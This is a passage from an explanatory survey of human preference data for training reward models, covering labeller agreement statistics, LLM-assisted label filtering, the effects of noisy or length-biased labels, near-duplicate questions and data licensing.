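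These checks can't detect paraphrases. They also can't remove the advantage of training on votes from the same website as a benchmark, which helps even if no question appears in both. The PPE Preference benchmark, for example, consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. Among the 39 datasets tested individually, the two collections of Chatbot Arena votes gave the best scores on that benchmark, 69.4% and 67.1%, although their overall averages were poor.

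RewardBench 2 is a better test because it came out in mid-2025, late in the project, and uses new questions written by people. The Skywork model scored 84.1% on it, while the public reward model with the previous best average across the seven benchmarks scored 76.5%. The Skywork model was still first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* appeared in March 2026.

It beat the older 70-billion-parameter model in five of the six categories there. The exception was Ties, which consists of questions with several equally good answers. It scored 81.2% in that category, while the older model scored 86.2%. The lower score isn't surprising, because a process that puts clear cases first and discards undecided ones gives a reward model little training on equally good answers.

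Some benchmarks also take their labels from language models. For example, RMB, one of the seven, is based on ratings from GPT-4. A reward model trained largely on machine-checked labels may match such a benchmark partly because it has learned the same preferences. In Skywork's internal test, the reward model agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is some reassurance, but the team gives few details of the test.

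The strongest evidence that the gains are useful comes from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 with different reward models and averaged its scores on four tests of chat ability. The average was 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 34.4 after training with the better of two older Skywork reward models, and 40.9 after training with the new one. Meta's chat version of the model averaged 40.2.

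The team also combined the language models used in labelling into a single judge, which averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the reward model those language models helped to train. Much of what the reward model learned may therefore be the language models' judgement, in a form that takes far less compute to run. The combined judge was better at recognising correct answers, while the reward model was better on RM-Bench and on human preferences.

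### Explaining old labels with a language model

In 2026, several teams used language models to recheck smaller sets of preference pairs and train reward models that write an evaluation before they choose. These models need explanations to learn from, but most datasets contain only labels.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, took about 109,000 pairs from Skywork's 80,000-pair set, HelpSteer3, and two sets of mathematics and programming pairs. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters explained each pair without seeing the label, in four steps:

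1. List the differences between the answers, with quotes, and mark each as material or immaterial.
2. Turn the material differences into criteria, without access to the full answers.
3. Judge both answers on each criterion.
4. Weigh these judgements and choose the better answer.

The team discarded a pair if the model's choice contradicted the original label or if a quote didn't match the text. They trained a smaller model on 50,000 of the remaining explanations. This model then judged each of the other pairs eight times, and only pairs it got right two to six times were eligible for reinforcement learning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same sources and the same two filters, and its team overlaps with that of *RIGHTDIFF*.

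Both papers found that rewarding a model only for choosing the right answer makes its explanations worse. On HelpSteer3 pairs in *RIGHTDIFF*, such training raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of right choices without good supporting evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. When the reward also depended on matching the reference explanations, accuracy reached 77.7% and that share fell to 4.6%. A language model wrote the reference explanations from the human feedback, so these results are only indirect evidence that the trained model's reasons match people's.

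*RIGHTDIFF* claims to beat all open reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench together, but its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The paper's best model, based on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, while Skywork's reward model with the same base scored 82.6%. The claim is therefore wrong, although this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods because Skywork had far more training pairs.

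### What the agreement filter selects for

A matching choice doesn't prove the explanation is sound. With only two options, a model can be right by luck or because of a surface feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's labellers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. If Qwen3.5 is similar, a filter that checks only the final choice and the accuracy of quotes lets through many bad explanations.

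An example in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows how this happens. A user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer people preferred. o3 gave the same reason as the human labeller, that the other answer broke the limit. o3-mini instead listed as strengths the chosen answer's emojis and its heading, which described the adverts as under 100 characters. Across HelpSteer3, even the best models gave only about 40% of the reasons people gave. Wang and colleagues conclude that human labels will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

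The filter removes pairs with wrong labels, as intended, but it also removes pairs that the large model misjudges and pairs on which people's preferences differ from the model's. Under *RIGHTDIFF*'s instructions, length, wording and decoration don't count unless the user asked for them or the answers are otherwise identical. If a labeller preferred the shorter of two correct answers because it was easier to read, the large model may well choose the longer one for an extra detail, and the filter would then remove the pair. Removing such pairs should reduce the length bias seen in HelpSteer3, but it also discards some real preferences for brevity.

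The losses could be large on questions with no single right answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three language models each agreed with people about 70% of the time on such questions. At that rate, the filter would discard about three pairs in ten.

A small test on grammar corrections suggests that the remaining pairs are clearer, though people still disagree with some of their labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared 50 pairs on which three language models had agreed unanimously with 50 on which they had split. Four people agreed with one another more often on the unanimous pairs. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the models' label on 77% of unanimous pairs and 58% of split ones.

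*RIGHTDIFF*'s second filter works in the opposite direction and removes pairs that the smaller model reliably judges correctly. It keeps a pair if the model gets it right in two to six of eight attempts. A pair that the model gets right 95% of the time has only a 6% chance of being kept, compared with 50% for one it gets right 80% of the time and 93% for a coin toss. The pairs used in reinforcement learning are therefore mostly ones that the large model judged as people did and the small model still judges unreliably. Training on them can bring the small model's judgments closer to the large model's, but pairs on which the large model disagrees with the human preference never reach this stage.

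## What labeller agreement shows and what it hides

Whether a filter removes mistakes or real preferences depends on why people disagreed. Most projects sum up disagreement in a single figure, but the figures from the cases so far can't be used to rank datasets.

| Project | Figure | What it compares | Ties and disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 73% | Two labellers | Half an agreement if only one calls a tie |
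| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | 72% | Two labellers | Pairs with a tie left out |
| GopherCite | At least 85% | A candidate and the researchers | Entry requirement, on 20 pairs |
| Sparrow | 67% | Labellers choosing the best of three replies | Ties left out |
| HelpSteer3 | Kappa of 0.890 | The scores that survived filtering | Outlying scores and the most disputed pairs already removed |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76–81% | Unaided people and the gold labels | Undecided pairs already removed |

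The same dataset can produce very different agreement figures. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA got a kappa of 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 after filtering and dropping ties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) got 0.389 in *Diverging Preferences*, where they inferred each labeller's preference from the ratings and kept the disputed pairs.

### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that every pair has one right choice and that each labeller independently makes the wrong one with probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

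agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If labellers err independently and at the same rate, WebGPT's 73% agreement implies an error rate e of about 0.16, so a single label is right about 84% of the time. The majority of three labels is right when at least two are right, which has probability 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16, or about 93%.

| Agreement between two labellers | One label is right | A majority of three is right |
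|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The formula is for two-way choices, but WebGPT also allowed ties. When only one of two labellers chooses a tie, counting that as half an agreement has the same effect on average as tossing a coin for the undecided labeller, so the approximation is reasonable.

If the researchers' choices are always right, two labellers who each match them 85% of the time would agree with each other on 74.5% of pairs. By this measure, GopherCite's standard looks much closer to WebGPT's.

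At WebGPT's error rate (e) of 16%, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels. Label errors also make an imperfect model look less accurate than it is. If it matches a share m of the labels, its true accuracy is (m − e) / (1 − 2e), so a model that matches 70% is right on about 79% of pairs.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three

A team collecting three labels can put them all on one pair or spread them over three pairs. At WebGPT's error rate, one label carries a little over a third of a bit of information about the right choice. Three labels therefore carry about 1.1 bits in total if they are on different pairs, but only about 0.7 if they are on the same pair, because the second and third mostly repeat the first.

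WebGPT's scaling trend supports the same conclusion. Accuracy rises by 1.8 points with each doubling of the number of training pairs, so training on a third as many would lower it by about 2.9 points, and the cleaner labels would have to make up that loss. Nakano and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues before them, were probably right to collect one label for most pairs.

Repeated labels make more sense when pairs are scarce or the answers are expensive to produce. Measuring disagreement also requires repeated labels, but only for a sample of pairs. Labelling 400 pairs twice gives an agreement rate with a standard error of about two percentage points.

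### Different disagreements behind the same figure

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and that opinion splits evenly on the other 54%. Two labellers would still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but nobody would be making mistakes, and the majority vote on a disputed pair would depend only on which labellers were asked. *How Humans Help LLMs* allows for this by treating a label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences.

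Three labels per pair can't distinguish these two situations, since all three labellers would agree on 60% of pairs in both. A fourth label can:

| How four labellers divide | Errors spread evenly | Full agreement or an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 39% | 27% |
| 2 to 2 | 11% | 20% |

How much a reward model could still improve depends partly on why labellers disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers and agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. That holds only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which expert opinion is evenly split. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the limit is 83% against single labels and 92% against a majority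 of three. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so it may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

Labellers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident tone fools every labeller on 10% of pairs and overall agreement is still 73%. A single label is then right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 82% of the time. Adding more labellers could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

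Shared mistakes are a particular worry with language models, which often learn from similar data. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models on 90% to 96%. By the formula above, the students would be right about 88% of the time and the models 96%. If their errors were all independent, a model and a student would agree on about 85% of pairs, and they agreed on 83%. The models therefore probably shared some errors, but not enough to explain most of their consistency. This check can't detect mistakes that models and people have in common, such as favouring long answers.

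### MultiPref: four labels on every pair

Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref in 2024. It contains 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and keeps every person's label. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues count 227 labellers and 5,323 different prompts in the dataset. After they filtered it by length, 26% of the labels were ties, the same share as in WebGPT's comparisons between model answers.

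Agreement in MultiPref is low. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. But the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, so all four people agreed on only about 2,200 pairs, or 21% of the dataset.

On 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, both experts chose one answer and both crowdworkers chose the other. This could easily happen even if the groups were interchangeable, though Jha presents it as a result of whom a project hires. Four similar people who agreed on 73% of two-way choices would produce opposite winners on about 7% of such pairs if errors were spread evenly, and on about 11% if opinion on the disputed pairs were evenly split. Showing that expertise matters would require comparing the split between experts and crowdworkers with splits between mixed groups.

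Much of the apparent disagreement depends on ties. When two people in a group differ, an analyst needs a rule for the group's verdict, and Jha found opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all pairs, depending on the rule. In a smaller test in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. If the two sides were picked about equally often, that kappa would mean each choice was right about 91% of the time.

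Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as disputed if labellers preferred different answers and at least one labeller felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were disputed. Three of the researchers then classified the causes of 50 disputes sampled from each dataset. A dispute could have several causes, and the table leaves out the two rarest causes.

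| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between labellers reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved style or an unclear request. For example, one labeller may prefer a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, while another prefers a 356-word answer.

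This is plausible, but the classification can't prove it. The researchers identified a likely reason for each dispute afterwards, and they agreed only moderately on the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). When two answers differ in length, researchers can always cite length as the reason for a dispute, even if one labeller simply clicked without much thought.

### How often people repeat their own choices

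If two people disagree because their tastes differ, each should choose the same answer again when asked later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer used their personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

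| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every changed verdict was a reversal. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could be from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Even so, the researchers were concerned enough to test their models only on the strong preferences.

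If the true rate is near 68%, two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would agree only 68% of the time. Individual inconsistency could then account for as much disagreement as the studies above found between different people. WebGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another more often than these participants agreed with themselves, so trained labellers are presumably more consistent. But none of these studies measured both self-agreement and agreement between people on the same pairs, which is necessary to separate differences in taste from inconsistency.

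Written reasons may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and sometimes asked them to justify a choice. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not point out the switch 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had rejected. One person who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then defended the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

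The experiment gives more reason to doubt the written justifications that GopherCite and HelpSteer collected than to doubt the labels. People can write a sensible reason for a choice they never made, so a sensible reason is weak evidence that they chose carefully. Wu takes the experiment as evidence that the labels themselves are unstable, but it doesn't quite show that, because participants made their choices before the switch, and ordinary labelling involves no switch. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness.

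### Separating carelessness from taste

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tried to identify careless people without knowing the right answers. They considered chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and pick one. If one answer always comes from a stronger model, attentive users should pick that model more often, while careless users should pick each about half the time. Cai and Li express this as

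P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin tossing to 1 for full attention. They estimate each user's η from their past choices and keep only the labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improved the models trained on the remaining data.

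Carelessness and divided opinion can look identical in the labels. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with p, the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model, equal to 0.6. Or p may be 1, with the user paying attention only a fifth of the time and picking at random otherwise. Cai and Li resolve this by having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate p, then assuming that p is the same for every user on average.

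That assumption would misclassify careful users who prefer the weaker model. The method also needs many labels from each person. If attentive users pick the stronger model 65% of the time, it takes about 90 choices per person to distinguish them fairly reliably from people choosing at random. HelpSteer3's labellers averaged only 20 to 30 choices each.

### Sending each pair to a person or a language model

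Many teams now have a language model label most pairs and save human effort for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this in four steps:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support them.
3. The team keeps the labels with strong support and flips those that the reward model strongly contradicts. People label pairs near the flipped ones in the ranking.
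4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trusted machine labels, then repeats the process.

The team reports that its labels on two datasets were as accurate as full human labelling, with 6% to 7% of the human work. One dataset was HH-RLHF, a set of Anthropic comparisons for which Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and labellers. If both groups were equally reliable, about 75% of each group's labels would be right, so matching the human labels in that dataset is a modest achievement.

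Routing items to people helps only if they do better than the model on those items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether statements were factual, a simpler task than comparing answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, well ahead of the people. On the items where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those items, which must have been about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

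This doesn't always work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) looked at questions on which a Claude Sonnet model gave inconsistent answers. When the model and the human participants disagreed about questions on world cultures, the people were right 33 times and the model 17. When they disagreed on a set of safety questions, the model was right 17 times and the people 11. Even on the cultural questions, the best combination of human and model answers scored 73.5%, compared with 72.8% for the model alone. Always picking whichever was right would have given 82.1%. Knowing when to ask a person is hard, and a model's uncertainty is only a rough guide. *AURA* (2026) uses the human labels collected so far to estimate where a person would overrule the model.

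The choice of language model also matters. Jha tested three models on MultiPref, and they agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. They also reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. Liu and colleagues showed Skywork's language models the answers in random order, which prevents an overall bias towards one position but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. They also asked each model more than once, which reduces that unreliability.

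### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can also measure the effect of wrong labels by adding some. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

The Bradley-Terry rule explains both results. If a share p of people prefer A and the researchers flip a share f of the labels, the share of labels for A becomes

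p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f.

With p at 84% and f at 30%, A gets 64% of the labels. The model can still rank the answers correctly, but the best-fitting score gap falls from 1.66 to 0.56, which is harder to distinguish from random variation. For close pairs, detecting the gap takes about 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons, or roughly six times as many when f is 30%.

The results in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fit this account. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. Results still followed the predicted trend with model size, though less closely, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise would take more comparisons.

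Random errors therefore harm training without ruining it, but errors that follow a pattern do much more damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, about half of which would be correct by chance. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels, either at random or depending on the answers' length, and trained a language model directly on the comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization.

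| Experiment | Change to the labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 25% made random | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 50% made random | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 10% flipped at random | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 40% flipped at random | 63.3% | 57.0% |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 10% flipped depending on length | 63.3% | 51.7% |
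| *Learning Where It Matters* | 40% flipped depending on length | 63.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping one label in ten according to length did more damage than flipping four in ten at random. Random errors partly cancel out across similar pairs, but the model learns a false rule from errors tied to length. An agreement rate can't reveal these length-related errors, because labellers who make the same mistake agree with one another.

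Wu ran similar experiments on HH-RLHF with two small reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by 0.9 points, which few teams would notice. The true loss was probably about twice that, because the test labels contain errors too. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one.

Wu also flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the models had learned. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did far less harm. People are probably least consistent on close pairs, but the experiment overstates the danger from ordinary hesitation because Wu reversed every close pair, while an inconsistent labeller gets about half of them right by chance.

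Finally, Wu used the models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half the labels flipped there was no improvement, because such labels contain no information.

### Discarding disputed pairs or modelling them

Researchers largely agree that disputed pairs don't belong in a test with one right answer. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (*Omni-Reward*, 2025) had three people label each item in a benchmark and removed 15% for conflicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for taking disagreement seriously, also recommend removing disputed items from tests. They found that a language-model judge named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. When models responded to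 a set of unclear requests from another benchmark by asking what the user meant, the judge marked them down in five cases out of six, although asking is often reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues found that training Bradley-Terry models on every individual label did not improve accuracy over training on majority labels. On MultiPref, accuracy was 64.8% with all labels and 66.3% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 67.8% and 68.3%. A team that wants only a single score per answer therefore has little reason to keep the minority's labels as separate training examples.

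However, majority labels make a reward model overconfident on disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's ratings and measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers. The gap was 1.57 when people agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most called a tie. A language model trained against these scores would learn to favour one side's preferred answer in a dispute almost as strongly as an answer everyone prefers.

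Their alternative gives each answer an average score and a variance. A high variance means that people are likely to disagree about the answer. On MultiPref, this model was as accurate as the ordinary one, at 66.4%, and better at spotting disputes. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it would rank the disputed one as more contentious 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model, which is slightly worse than guessing. But 62% is still too low for a team to rely on when deciding which pairs need special treatment.

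In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a group of reward models. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error. Groups of two to four models predicted the vote shares better than any single model that always backs one answer could.

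That is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% split by scoring the two answers 0.85 apart. But it can't represent two camps, and when used for best-of-n, it will choose the majority's favourite every time. Developers could instead use several reward models to train separate language models and let users pick the one that suits them. Halpern and colleagues tested how well the group of reward models matched the votes and whether its members ranked answers differently, but not whether users were happier with the result.

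Kaufmann and colleagues use disagreement more simply, to measure how strong a preference is. If all four labellers choose the same answer in one pair and only three do in another, their method trains the reward model to score the answers in the first pair further apart. On RewardBench 2, this scored 3.0 points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match it. Asking labellers how strongly they felt gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and timing how quickly they answered didn't help.

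This is the best evidence so far that disagreement is useful for training a model that still gives each answer one score. But every pair had four labels, and Kaufmann and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the same pairs. They did not test whether it would beat training on four times as many pairs with one label each, which would use the same labelling budget.

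## What old questions and old answers carry into a reward model

More labels can establish which of two answers people prefer, but they can't change who asked the question or why. A team that reuses existing questions also inherits the corpus's duplicates and its users' assumptions, and if it reuses finished comparisons, it inherits the answers of old models too.

### Near-duplicate questions

People on a busy forum ask the same questions repeatedly. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured how often this happens in ELI5. They searched for the seven training questions most similar to each of 300 questions from the validation set, which developers keep out of training to check their models. Crowdworkers judged whether each pair asked roughly the same thing and found at least one paraphrase for 81% of the validation questions.

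Fan and colleagues had tried to keep such pairs apart by comparing wording, which misses paraphrases. The measured overlap also depends on who or what checks for it. An automatic classifier found paraphrases for only 44% of the validation questions. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) used another language model to measure similarity in meaning and found significant overlap, but less than earlier work had reported.

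Overlap between training and test questions inflates test results because a model can reuse a training answer. For each test question, Krishna and colleagues took seven similar training questions and copied the longest answer to any of them. They scored the copies with ROUGE-L, which measures word sequences shared with human answers. The copies scored 18.5, above two published systems that search for evidence (17.4 and 14.1). But a random training answer scored 15.5, which also beat one of those systems, so the measure is poor. In the researchers' own system, overlap helped much more with finding evidence than with writing. The system ranked a correct Wikipedia page first for 17.0% of validation questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 10.4% of the rest, but its answers to the two groups scored 24.6 and 24.2, respectively.

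A gap between repeated and new questions doesn't always come from the training set. Nakano and colleagues tested the imitation-only WebGPT model on TriviaQA, shortening its answers with a copy of GPT-3 that they had trained on only 256 TriviaQA questions.

| System | Accuracy on questions repeated from the training set | Accuracy on other questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 75.9% | 52.9% | 23.0 |
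| GPT-3 with WebGPT's answers | 86.3% | 65.3% | 21.0 |
| UnitedQA-E, trained on far more TriviaQA questions | 89.3% | 62.7% | 26.6 |

The first two systems were given very little of that training set, yet their gaps are nearly as large as UnitedQA-E's, so most of the gap must have another cause. Perhaps the questions people repeat are easier, or GPT-3's web training data included them.

A reward model can look more accurate on held-out comparisons than it would be on new questions. Nakano and colleagues used different questions at each training stage, but two different posts can ask the same thing. The problem was probably modest for WebGPT, because its reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which covered at most 6% of ELI5's questions. Krishna and colleagues' crowdworkers found an average of 2.8 paraphrases per question in the whole training set. If the WebGPT team drew its questions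 at random, about 15% of the held-out questions would have had at least one of those paraphrases in training. For a project that used the whole corpus, the share would be 81%.

Krishna and colleagues suggest using a search model and human checks to remove paraphrases, or holding out entire topics, such as sport. They advise splitting the whole corpus again, because deleting duplicates from the existing test sets would leave too few questions.

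### What the askers wanted

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that people go to "Explain Like I'm Five" for original explanations as well as simple ones, but WebGPT's criteria covered neither originality nor simplicity. Labellers had to judge how useful an answer would be to the asker using criteria that left out the main reason people ask questions there.

The reward model can't infer this reason from the question alone. For example, the forum's name, not the text of the question about "bad" words, indicated that the asker wanted a simple answer.

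Reward models often fail to pick the answer that suits a question's purpose, even when the question states it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases, each with four answers in different styles. Language models rewrote the original question in four ways, so that each version suited one of the answers. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. The best reward model picked the intended answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models also did most of the checking, so some of the intended answers may be debatable, but 49% is still low for questions that state what the person needs.

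Zhou and Li had to rewrite the questions they took from existing datasets because the originals were too general to favour one style of answer. A labeller comparing two answers to a general question has to guess its purpose or rely on personal taste, and the reward model then learns that guess or taste.

### Assumptions in the question

WebGPT tended to accept what a question took for granted, and Nakano and colleagues ran a small test of this. They chose 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions and wrote three questions about each, one sceptical, one neutral and one that assumed the belief was true. On the moon landing, they asked whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. (The published list has 21 topics, which would make 63.)

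The team marked an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims. Questions that assumed a false belief tended to get inaccurate answers more often. The models, particularly the largest, rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the question's wording had no clear effect on this.

With about 20 questions per wording, one model's results on two wordings would have to differ by around 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The team call the evidence only suggestive. They tested finished answers, so the results don't separate the reward model's influence from that of GPT-3 or the search engine. But the reward model chose those answers, and few of its training questions were loaded.

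The other test used a single question, "What does a wedding look like?", which the imitation-only model answered 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture (two on Croatia, one on India and one on Vietnam). Eight answers noted that weddings vary, but seven of those included a typically Western detail. The reward model gave its highest score to an answer saying there is no standard *American* wedding, so best-of-64 sampling would have shown the user that answer.

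We can't tell from one question how common this problem is. Nakano and colleagues list several possible sources of it, including GPT-3's training text, search results, the labellers and the researchers themselves. Borrowing questions from an English-language forum makes the problem harder to notice, because askers and labellers who share a background will rarely object to an assumption they both hold.

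### Questions that are too easy

A comparison provides little training signal if both answers are good. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q and makes two independent attempts, the chance that exactly one is right is 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that one answer is right | Pairs with one right and one wrong answer | Labelling time per such pair, at ten minutes a comparison |
|---|---|---|
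| 50% | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 18% | 56 minutes |
| 98% | 4% | 4 hours 15 minutes |

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve. When two answers are about equally good, labellers must choose by length, tone or layout, which may have caused some of the biases in earlier datasets. NVIDIA's team suspected that easy prompts from early 2023 explained the weak preferences in HelpSteer3's multilingual part.

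One remedy is to choose questions on which the current model is inconsistent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team first looked for hard prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward scores, but this mostly found differences in style and conversation length, as expected, because Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts. The team had more confidence in prompts whose answers received widely varying scores.

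Another remedy is to create a difference between the answers, but the difference must not be obvious. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took about 50,000 of its 82,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. To make more pairs, the team had one model rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off-topic, then had a stronger model answer the rewritten prompt. They labelled that fluent but misdirected answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the original prompt. A reward model can't get such a pair right by favouring the more polished text. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, warns that if researchers plant errors in good answers, the reward model tends to learn the traces of the editing.

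### Permission to use the text

Hugging Face's version of ELI5 was a script that downloaded posts from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and began charging for heavy use of its API that July. Older copies of Reddit text, including SHP, still circulate, but a new project can't update them under the old access terms.

Reddit now sells access to its data. In its 2024 stock-market filing, the company valued its data licences at $203 million, over terms of two to three years. Google and OpenAI both announced agreements with Reddit that year. A university group can't easily pay such prices.

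Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots kept collecting posts after Anthropic said it had blocked them. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies over Reddit text taken from Google's search results. The complaint against Anthropic alleges breach of Reddit's user agreement and unfair competition, among other claims. It does not allege copyright infringement, and users keep the copyright in their own posts. Anyone who reuses forum text may therefore have to consider both the site's terms and the writers' rights.

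Shared chat logs can be riskier to use than their licences suggest. The person who scraped a set of ShareGPT conversations could license the collection, but could not give away the users' rights. Users also may not expect strangers to read their conversations. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that made shared ChatGPT conversations findable through search engines, after personal details had appeared in search results. WildChat is less risky because its users agreed to publication beforehand. The chatbot's replies in both collections raise a separate question about the provider's terms, which NVIDIA avoided by generating new replies.

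### Why comparisons age

A comparison records a choice between two particular answers, so what a reward model learns from it depends on the models that wrote them. Suppose an early model often leaves out half of the explanation. Labellers will prefer its longer answers, and the reward model will learn to favour length. If a later model explains everything in four sentences, the reward model will still favour longer answers, even though the extra text is now padding and every label was correct when the labeller gave it.

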